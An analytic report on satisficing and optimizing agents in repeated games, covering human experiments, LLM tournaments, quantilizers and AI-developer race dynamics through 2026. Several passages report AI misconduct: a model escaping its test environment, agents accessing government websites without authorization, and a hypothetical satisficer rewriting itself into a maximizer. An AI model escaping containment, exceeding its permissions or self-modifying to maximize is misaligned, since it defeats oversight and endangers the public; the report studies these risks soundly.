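A cooperator surrounded by other cooperators gets a good payoff and becomes more cooperative. It is only repeating what worked, though it seems to be returning a favor. Success makes a defector defect even more, so it doesn't return its neighbors' cooperation. In the simulations, the drop in cooperation among players who had just defected was much milder. These players were mostly unlikely to cooperate anyway, and the model reverses one intended move in five by mistake.

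The simulated players matched human behavior only when their aspiration was between 0, the payoff for being exploited, and 1, the payoff for mutual defection. These are the "modest" players from the evolutionary models, who are satisfied with mutual defection. With an aspiration of 2, as in win-stay, lose-shift, simulated players cooperated more often after defecting than after cooperating, which is the opposite of what people do. So if people are satisficers of this kind, the results in which fixed aspirations between P and R lead to cooperation don't apply to them, because their aspirations are too low. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that low aspirations may have evolved as protection against constant defectors, who can exploit win-stay, lose-shift. In the public goods experiments they cite, between 2.5 and 33 percent of participants never contributed.

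This is indirect evidence, because Ezaki and colleagues compared their simulations with general patterns from earlier experiments and didn't fit the model to individual people's choices. Other explanations are possible:

- **People may learn a rule for responding to others.** Cimini and Sánchez proposed such a model in 2014. Ezaki and colleagues object that moody behavior is built into it, since it appears whenever cooperation survives at all.
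- **Groups may contain different types of people.** Someone who always defects will look unresponsive after defecting. A mixture of types could therefore produce part of the pattern without any learning.
- **People may cooperate to influence others.** In *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans* (2017), some participants learned that their group would be told how they had behaved. This tripled their initial cooperation, although the design prevented them from learning anything about payoffs during the game.

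The strategic explanation fits the Cournot experiment, where many people gave up profit to steer their opponent. A satisficer that reacts only to its latest payoff wouldn't do this. Yet reinforcement learning, which uses only a player's own payoffs, came closest on average to predicting people's outputs against the programs. Predicting that people would repeat their last output also worked fairly well. A player who leads by producing 54 every round looks the same as a satisficer whose payoff meets its aspiration level.

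People also play differently against each other than against programs. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with an earlier duopoly experiment between people, in which average output was 9 percent below the Nash level. Against the programs, it was 33 percent above. The ranking of the learning rules was also almost reversed, and best response and fictitious play described people best when they played each other. Whether a person looks like a satisficer or an optimizer therefore depends partly on the opponent.

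### From 40 rounds to long-run survival

These experiments show that people can learn to exploit a simple rule within 40 rounds, but such sessions are too short to test the main theorems about satisficers, which assume that aspirations change slowly. A satisficer that looks stubborn or easily exploited after 40 rounds may still be adjusting.

The size and form of the stakes also matter. When Dürsch and colleagues paid laboratory players a fixed 10 euros instead of a share of their profits, average output rose from 42.3 to 47.7, about the same as on the internet. People were more aggressive when mistakes didn't reduce their pay. The possibility of bankruptcy might make real firms more careful still, or it might make ruining a rival worthwhile. No program in the experiment could go out of business, and none became more or less common because of its profits.

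Suppose some firms ("leaders") always produce 54, the rest use trial and error, and firms meet in random pairs for very long games. In theory, two trial-and-error firms end up close to collusion and earn about 1,458 each, based on the benchmark profits. A leader also earns about 1,458 against a trial-and-error firm, which earns 729, but two leaders earn nothing. If a tenth of all firms are leaders, they average about 1,312 and the trial-and-error firms about 1,385. Selection by profit would therefore eliminate the leaders, even though they earn twice as much as any trial-and-error firm they meet.

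Best responders would be less successful at keeping leaders out, because they earn only 1,296 against each other. Leaders would spread until they made up about 18 percent of the population. But 40 rounds may not be enough for two trial-and-error firms to start colluding, and an opponent that varies its output might earn more than 1,458 against them. The calculation would then no longer show that trial-and-error firms can keep competitors out.

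## AI agents in repeated games, and agents designed not to maximize

Large language models can play repeated games without special training. A researcher describes the rules and the past moves in a prompt, and the model replies with its next move. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used this method to enter small models from OpenAI and Google in evolutionary tournaments. The models played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and were instructed to maximize their total score.

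Most tournaments started with 24 agents: two copies of each model and two of each of ten classic strategies. The classic strategies included win-stay, lose-shift and a "Bayesian" optimizer, which infers its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply to it. Types with above-average payoffs gained copies from one phase to the next. The table shows how many copies of four types were in the fifth and last phase.

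| Chance that a match ends after each round | OpenAI | Gemini | Win-stay, lose-shift | Bayesian optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, older models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10%, newer models | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 25%, newer models | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75%, newer models | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

In the last of these tournaments, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent of its moves and died out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2 percent and took over two thirds of the population. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Cooperation was unlikely to do well there. Even against grim trigger, which defects forever once its opponent has defected, cooperating scores as well as defecting only if the probability of another round is at least one half, and here it was one quarter.

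Another tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the most forgiving of the three models. It cooperated 63 percent of the time right after its partner had exploited it, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Claude grew from four copies to five, Gemini grew from four to six, and GPT-4o mini fell to three. But this was a mild test of forgiveness, because the only other opponents were the Bayesian optimizer and a player that moved at random, which had disappeared by the fourth phase.

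We can estimate how much forgiveness would lower a model's score against a more hostile opponent, one that always defects. If Claude 3 Haiku responded in the same way to this opponent, it would cooperate about half the time and average 0.49 per round, while its opponent would average 3.1. Gemini would average 0.86, close to the 1 it could get by always defecting.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies means little. They also say that win-stay, lose-shift became less effective once Gemini improved. The newer Gemini averaged 37.7 points per match against it, compared with 29.3 for the older one, and they attribute the increase to the newer model cooperating more. But with these payoffs, no player can average more than 3 points per round against win-stay, lose-shift, apart from at most 2 extra points for a well-timed final defection. The newer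 model's matches must therefore have lasted at least 11.9 rounds on average, compared with the 9.6 expected under the rules, so much of the difference in scores may come from matches that happened to run long.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a broader test, in which language models played against 240 classic strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, such as tit-for-tat. They detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, but adapted less well than people do.

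### Models tested in 2026

Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the largest study so far. The prompts follow a format from Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe the payoffs in words and give the moves neutral labels such as J and F, so that a word like "defect" can't influence the model.

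The models played similarly in competitive games but very differently in games that reward cooperation, most of which lasted ten rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
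| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

The reported forgiveness rate is far lower for Opus 4.6 than for Claude 3 Haiku, but the two studies measured it differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros counted only rounds in which the model itself had just cooperated. Affonso counted every round after a partner's defection, including long stretches of mutual defection with opponents that never cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that forgives a constant defector 4.5 percent of the time scores less than 0.05 points per round below what it would score if it never forgave.

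Earlier versions of a model are a poor guide to how the next version will play. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The estimates for individual frontier models are also rough, because each model played each game only once against each opponent, and all the opponents were fixed strategies.

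In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied how cooperative agents fare when most of the population is hostile. Four models wrote complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma rather than choosing each move, and a model from the same company turned each strategy into code. Each of the four wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Agents of these three types then competed in populations of 12, where types with higher payoffs tended to spread until only one type was left.

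With strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive agents took over in only 12 percent of runs when they made up eight of the 12 agents at the start. They would have taken over in 67 percent if payoffs made no difference. The cooperative strategies retaliated, so they earned 1.9 per round against aggressive agents. Cooperative agents earned 3 per round from each other, while aggressive agents earned only 1 from each other. By these figures, a cooperative agent in the starting population averages 2.2 per round and an aggressive one 1.3.

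Most of this advantage disappeared when each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed by error. Claude's aggressive agents then took over in 60 percent of runs, and across all four models and three prompt styles, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 percent.

When Claude first criticized and rewrote its strategies, aggressive agents also took over more often, in 59 percent of runs without errors. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that this kind of prompt may make aggression more viable. But the rewritten aggressive strategies averaged 2.4 against each other, which means they had become fairly cooperative, and a population of them would be much better off than a population of constant defectors.

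### Satisficing or something that looks like it

A player's reaction to each outcome gives some indication of whether it is a satisficer. The table shows how often each player cooperates after each outcome of the previous round, for the models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's three-company tournament and for two kinds of satisficer.

| Player | Both cooperated | Only it cooperated | Only it defected | Both defected |
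|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Modest satisficer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Bayesian optimizer | 100% | 4% | 48% | 4% |

None of the models plays like win-stay, lose-shift, which always returns to cooperation after mutual defection. Gemini comes close to the modest satisficer, which is content with the mutual defection payoff. But a modest satisficer that opens with cooperation makes the same moves as grim trigger, so we can't tell from these figures whether Gemini was satisfied with its payoff or punishing its opponent.

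Other evidence suggests that Gemini was not satisficing. A satisficer reacts only to the payoffs it has received, but Gemini stopped cooperating when matches became very short. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten, whereas a satisfied player would have kept cooperating. In a sample of written explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros analyzed, Gemini referred to how long the game might last in about 95 percent of its explanations and to its opponent's likely behavior in about three quarters.

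Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. It cooperates in the last round, as a satisfied satisficer would, but Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, since its explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit. Alternatively, the model may not reason backward from the end of the game.

Some studies label models' behavior as win-stay, lose-shift. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that this strategy best described GPT-4o's play, at 34.1 percent, ahead of unconditional cooperation at 26.4 percent. Models tended toward win-stay, lose-shift when prompted in English and Chinese, and toward constant defection more often in Arabic and Vietnamese. A fixed aspiration level wouldn't explain this difference, because the rules and payoffs were identical.

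*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found only half of the satisficing pattern in repeated negotiations over shared resources. Agents changed their allocation after 84.3 percent of the rounds that fell short of the best joint result, but repeated it after only 51.5 percent of the rounds in which their claims stayed within what was available. A satisficer whose aspiration was met in those rounds would have repeated its allocation almost every time.

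A better test would give a model the same choice, with the same known payoffs, after a run of either good or bad results. The earlier results should affect a satisficer's choice but not an optimizer's.

### Quantilizers

Some AI safety researchers want to build agents that stop short of maximizing. They worry that the goal a designer writes down usually leaves something out, and that an agent pursuing it as hard as possible may do something harmful that the designer never considered. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

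A quantilizer needs a goal and a base distribution, which describes how likely each action would be if, for example, a person were choosing. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10 percent of what people would ordinarily do. At q = 1 it imitates them, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an optimizer limited to actions that people sometimes take.

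A quantilizer never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution is human behavior, and people would take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks with flawed goals. In one, the designer wanted a simulated robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an optimizer learned to fall over. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers by the designer's real standard in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game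 that was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Taylor's work and mentions that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". The phrase seems to refer to a series of decisions, not to play against a clever opponent. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which a person would take 1 percent of the time. A person would cause the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each action ten times as likely, so the risk could rise to one in a thousand.

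The agent could instead choose a whole plan at once, which restores the original guarantee but makes the agent much less effective. If it makes 100 independent decisions and the payoffs of ordinary actions follow a bell curve, picking each action from the top 10 percent raises the average payoff by about 1.75 standard deviations. Picking a plan from the top 10 percent of plans raises it by only about 0.18 standard deviations per decision, because good and bad choices mostly cancel out within a plan.

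*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to situations where each decision affects the next, and shows that a good policy is not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one. The method assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. An opponent using win-stay, lose-shift would fit this assumption, but one that learns to exploit the quantilizer might not.

### Agents that aim for a set return

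Jobst Heitzig and collaborators have worked on agents that aim for an exact expected return. An apple-picking robot with a target of 100 would try to pick 100 apples on average, whereas an ordinary satisficer would also accept 1,000.

A project supervised by Heitzig built this idea into Q-learning. The agent picks an action whose estimated long-run value equals its target, rather than favoring the action with the highest value. If no action matches the target, it randomizes between the actions with the nearest values above and below. For example, if its target is 4 and its actions are worth 2, 6 and 10, it picks each of the first two with probability one half.

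The hard part is updating the target after each step. The agent can subtract what it just received from the target, but a lucky result may leave it with a target it can no longer reach. In one example, an agent with a target of 10 gets 15 half the time and 10 the other half, so it averages 12.5. A more sophisticated method, aspiration rescaling, sets each new target between the worst and best returns still possible. If the agent's estimates are correct, its average return matches the original target.

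But this agent has to learn how much each action is worth and how well or badly things could go afterward, which is much harder than learning only which action is best, as a Q-learner does. Early results were promising when the agent repeatedly chose among a few options with fixed average payoffs, but in more complex tasks, rescaling often did worse than simple subtraction. Early in training, the agents underestimated what they could earn, so they chose the most rewarding actions and overshot their targets. They then learned to compensate by avoiding rewards toward the end of each attempt. A later version of rescaling caught up with subtraction in a boat-racing task after a million training steps, but still performed poorly in a simple navigation task.

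### Do satisficers turn into maximizers?

Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficing may not make a powerful AI any safer. His satisficer aims for a certain level of expected utility, such as nine paperclips, and can rewrite its own program. A paperclip maximizer will produce at least as many paperclips on average as an agent that settles for less, so turning itself into a maximizer is an easy way for the satisficer to reach its target.

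A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer. The satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it is offered 9 and can refuse them to get 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5 on average, which is below its target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and therefore expect 9 on average, which meets the target.

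There are several replies:

- A satisficer that can commit to a whole plan doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it can plan to refuse the 9 paperclips. Armstrong accepted this but pointed out that such an agent already behaves like a maximizer in this situation.
- If the satisficer expects to reach its target anyway, it has no need to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would also reach the target. The satisficer is then indifferent, so the outcome depends on how it breaks ties, and the word "want" in his title is too strong.
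- An agent that wants between 8 and 11 paperclips would not become a maximizer of paperclips, because it would end up with too many. Armstrong considered this a maximizer with a different goal, and the disagreement became one about words. Heitzig's agents, which aim for an exact return, avoid the problem in a similar way.
- A quantilizer would build a maximizer only rarely if people rarely do so, according to MIRI. This protection is only as good as the base distribution.

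Armstrong also made an exception for cases in which other agents penalize maximizers, and this exception can matter a great deal in repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, a satisficer using win-stay, lose-shift averages 4 against a patient optimizer. If it turned itself into a no-regret learner, it would end up defecting, and its average payoff would fall to 2. A forward-looking optimizer would avoid this mistake, but only by continuing to cooperate as the satisficer did.

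The satisficers in most of this report's theorems and tournaments can't rewrite themselves, because they choose from a fixed list of actions. S++ is closer to Armstrong's satisficer, since some of the strategies it can choose are optimizers. But S++ abandons those strategies if their payoffs fall below its aspiration level, whereas Armstrong's satisficer, once it had become a maximizer, would have nothing left to stop it from maximizing.

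### Untested against optimizing opponents

No published study appears to have tested quantilizers or Heitzig's agents against optimizing opponents in repeated games. The Q-learning project left games with and without maximizers to future work, and Carey's tasks each involved a single agent.

The closest experiment, in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024), used a different kind of satisficer. It put three simulated satisficers in a public goods game with an optimizer trained by deep reinforcement learning. The satisficers followed a version of the rule that Ezaki and colleagues had used to model people. In each of 25 rounds, every player had one token and got back 0.4 for each token that anyone contributed. Total contributions were 8 to 9 percent higher than in groups of four satisficers. The optimizer had learned to influence the others through its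 own contributions alone.

But the optimizer's reward depended on how much the others contributed, not on its own payoff. The experiment shows that an optimizer can learn to steer satisficers toward cooperation, but it does not show how much a selfish optimizer would have taken from them.

The results for ordinary satisficers don't carry over to the safety designs either, because neither design follows the aspiration rule of repeating an action whose payoff was high enough. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of a distribution of actions. Suppose the distribution comes from people who cooperate in 60 percent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the quantilizer ranks the two moves by their payoff in the current round, which always puts defection first. With q = 0.5, the best half of the distribution contains all the defections (40 percent of all moves) and enough cooperation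 to fill the other 10 percent, so the quantilizer defects 80 percent of the time. With q at 0.4 or below, it always defects. It would have a reason to cooperate only if it ranked whole strategies by their long-run payoff.

An agent that aims for an exact return has a different weakness. Suppose its target is 3 per round in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and an optimizer defects at random in a quarter of all rounds. Cooperating then earns the agent exactly 3 on average, while defecting would earn it 4.25, which is above its target. If the agent treats the optimizer's behavior as fixed, it keeps cooperating, and the optimizer averages 4.25. Win-stay, lose-shift would retaliate, which makes the exploitation unprofitable.

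## What the results imply for competing AI developers

The question of whether satisficers survive applies to AI companies in two ways. A developer might stop at a level of capability or profit that it considers good enough while its rivals keep pursuing more. The AI agents that developers sell may also negotiate and trade with each other, and some may be satisficers and others optimizers. The results on repeated games apply more directly to the agents, which can follow an exact rule and play the same game thousands of times. They apply to the companies only by analogy, since none of the theorems describes AI developers. The payoffs in the examples here only illustrate how an argument works.

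### Agents that meet each other

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to cause harm. Developers keep the versions of an agent that do well in training, and customers buy the agents that get them good results. Hammond and colleagues warn that if agents compete, this selection may favor aggressive, deceptive or spiteful ones.

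Which type of agent customers buy depends on how they measure success. In the earlier population with four win-stay, lose-shift players for every defector, the defectors beat every satisficer they met but earned less overall. A customer who tests the two types against each other will buy the defector, while one who compares total earnings will buy the satisficer. Head-to-head tests would push the market toward defectors, which earn only 2 from each other.

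Buyers can also influence which agents interact. Satisficers do better when they deal mostly with other satisficers, and companies that buy agents could agree to trade only through those that pass a test of how they treat their partners. Developers that compete for the same customers can't choose their rivals this way.

### A pause as a move in a repeated game

Suppose two developers decide before each new generation of models whether to race or to hold back until their safety work has caught up. Each developer scores 5 for racing alone, 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If the rival plays win-stay, lose-shift, a forward-looking developer should hold back if it values its payoff from the next generation at least half as much as its payoff from the current one.

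Ordinary impatience alone wouldn't make a developer race. If a new generation starts every six months and investors want a return of 15 percent a year, a payoff from the next generation is worth 93 percent as much as the same payoff from this one. The developer would race only if it also thought there was more than a 46 percent chance that the competition would end before the next decision.

The calculation changes if racing can end the competition. Suppose the developer values each generation at 90 percent of the one before, which makes lasting cooperation worth 40. Racing once and then restoring cooperation would normally reduce its payoff by 0.8. But racing alone also brings some chance of a decisive win, after which the rival never catches up. The table shows how large that chance must be to make racing worthwhile.

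| Value of a decisive win | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| 50 (a payoff of 5 per generation forever) | 7.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 400 | 0.25% |

The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a developer that believes it can win decisively, because a rival that has lost for good can't retaliate. Such a developer will race even if it is wrong about its chances, and a rival that expects this has a reason to race first.

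A developer that takes into account the risk of an accident from which nobody recovers has one more reason to hold back, but a satisficer responds only to payoffs it has already received. Suppose each racing developer has a 2 percent chance per generation of causing such an accident, and both are content with the payoff of 2 from racing together. After 18 generations, an accident is more likely than not to have happened, and until it does, neither developer has a reason to change course. Retaliation also becomes dangerous, because the only way to punish a racing rival in this game is to race too.

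### What models of the AI race add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race that happens only once. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams.

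Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It gains by doing so if s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), its expected payoff from letting the leader win, where e is how much less it values a safe win by the leader than a safe win of its own. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without giving the other team a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80 percent if e = 1 and 60 percent if e = 0.5.

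Information about skill makes this race more dangerous. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the risk averages 67 percent when both teams know both skills and 50 percent when neither team knows either skill. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. Visibility helps cooperation in repeated games because players can respond to what they see, but this race has no later round.

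*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race with several rounds. In each round, a company can develop safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster and cheaper, but a setback may wipe out everything the company has gained. When the final prize is close, companies that ignore safety tend to win it. Starting out safely and then copying a rival doesn't help much in such a race, because a company that does this falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

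Whether unsafe development is bad for the companies as a group depends on the chance of a setback. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and only the final prize counts. If the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, companies do better when all of them are unsafe, because the prize arrives sooner. Above 33 percent, they do better when all of them are safe. But when the two types are equally common, safe companies don't spread unless the chance is above 78 percent, because an unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe company gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

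These figures count only what the companies gain and lose. If an accident also harms the public, unsafe development becomes a bad choice for society at a risk below 33 percent.

### The slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The statement described what amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies and countries might need more time but competition discourages each of them from slowing down alone.

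Some companies slowed down anyway. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to that of a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

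The next month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. Later in September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and then held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the training pause came after AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization.

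*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

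OpenAI's pauses resemble the lose-shift half of win-stay, lose-shift, since the company changed course after bad results. Anthropic's delay fits the pattern less well, because Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic does have a target, but it concerns security and alignment, and the company intends to continue once it meets that target. No developer in this account has declared its present capabilities good enough, so these events are evidence about restraint under competition and only indirectly about satisficing.

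Simultaneous slowdowns by AI companies may not show reciprocity. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown by legislators. Companies responding to the same political threat will slow down at about the same time, even if none of them is responding to the others.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

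The waiting period matters more in the model. A developer that observed the 14-day wait throughout AI's takeover of AI research would fully automate that research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work would be automated about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Under generous assumptions, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

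If these estimates are right, Anthropic's survival after the pretraining delay will be weak evidence that restraint can survive competition, because a company can easily recover from losing three days. But the three-day estimate covers only the delay, and moving 100 people away from capability work may set the company back further.

### Which conditions hold

Two satisficers can learn to cooperate while seeing only their own payoffs, so in principle developers wouldn't need to watch each other. But a rival's secret training run may not affect a developer's revenue until the new model comes out months later. Suppose the race has a 30 percent chance of ending each quarter. If rivals notice a breach and respond within a quarter, δ is 0.7, well above the threshold of 0.5. If they need two quarters, a round is twice as long and δ falls to 0.49, just below the threshold.

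A pause is especially hard to verify from outside. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another expected a whistleblower to expose such a trick. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a more reliable method. He wanted to place outside evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and he called this the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

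Developers release one generation of models after another, so the competition repeats, and nobody knows which round will be the last. But the results on cooperation depend on what players believe about the future. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A developer that concludes the race is nearly over has less reason to care about retaliation, as in Han and colleagues' short race.

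Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that falls six weeks behind can still sell its models, and the market results suggest that it can survive on lower profits, particularly with a large cash reserve. Those results don't apply if second place becomes worthless. Neither do proofs about long-run average payoffs, which ignore temporary losses because they assume the player always gets to play the next round.

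Growing payoffs can make cooperation easier. If all payoffs double with each generation, the next round matters twice as much, and the threshold for δ drops from 1/2 to 1/4. This holds only if racing today doesn't affect who gets tomorrow's payoffs, but racing does affect this when models help build their successors. A six-week lead puts a rival about 19 percent ahead if its capabilities double every 24 weeks, and makes it twice as capable if they double every six weeks.

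Rapid growth is also a problem for a developer with a fixed idea of what is good enough. A product that earns adequate profits this year may have few buyers next year, and a developer that adjusts its target slowly may notice too late.

Cooperation between two developers is worth less if a third can overtake both. The models in which satisficing firms settle into collusion leave out new entrants. In AI, these are mainly Chinese companies, and Berkowitz found no similar move toward restraint in China. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wrote in September that a slowdown longer than the US lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

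The lead therefore acts as a buffer, like the slack in a profitable firm. If each six-week pause shortened the lead by the full six weeks, four to eight pauses would use it up. If each pause shortened it by two to three days, it would take at least 60.

In Schaffer's duopoly model, a firm can outlast a profit maximizer by acting in ways that hurt the maximizer more than they hurt the firm itself. If investors care mainly about which AI developer is ahead, holding back puts a developer at a disadvantage even when it is profitable. The first reaction to Anthropic's delay did not fit this concern. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading, after dipping below their initial offering price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, and the same essay proposed laws that would also bind Anthropic's rivals.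 Altman seems to have been less sure that investors would be patient. Berkowitz reported that he ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

Developers also lack an advantage that SALT agents had in the tournaments, where they met each other often enough to help SALT spread. The leading AI developers all compete in largely the same market, so a cautious developer constantly faces the least cautious one.

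Hiring may be a partial exception. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He describes a "race to the top" in which he asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Restraint here helps a developer recruit, which reduces the disadvantage of holding back alone, though we have only Amodei's word for how strong the effect is.

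### Agreeing on a limit

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to make restraint measurable. Developers would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before the later stages of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

In OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules and said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so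 for now it depends entirely on how the companies react to each other.

A capability limit that rises as safety methods improve is the closest thing in this debate to an aspiration level. A developer may keep improving its models until they reach the limit, and then it must stop. Unlike this limit, an ordinary aspiration level changes with past payoffs.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to start the process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests this could be dangerous, since rivals that learn they are just behind may cut safety to get ahead. Cooperation requires developers to know whether their rivals are keeping to the rules, but a loss figure reveals both whether a rival is doing so and where it stands in the race.

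On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures "in kind" and said he was eager to work on shared measures. This is the clearest case of reciprocity between the two companies, although sharing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

Kaplan also thinks that loss alone would make a poor limit. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

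| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

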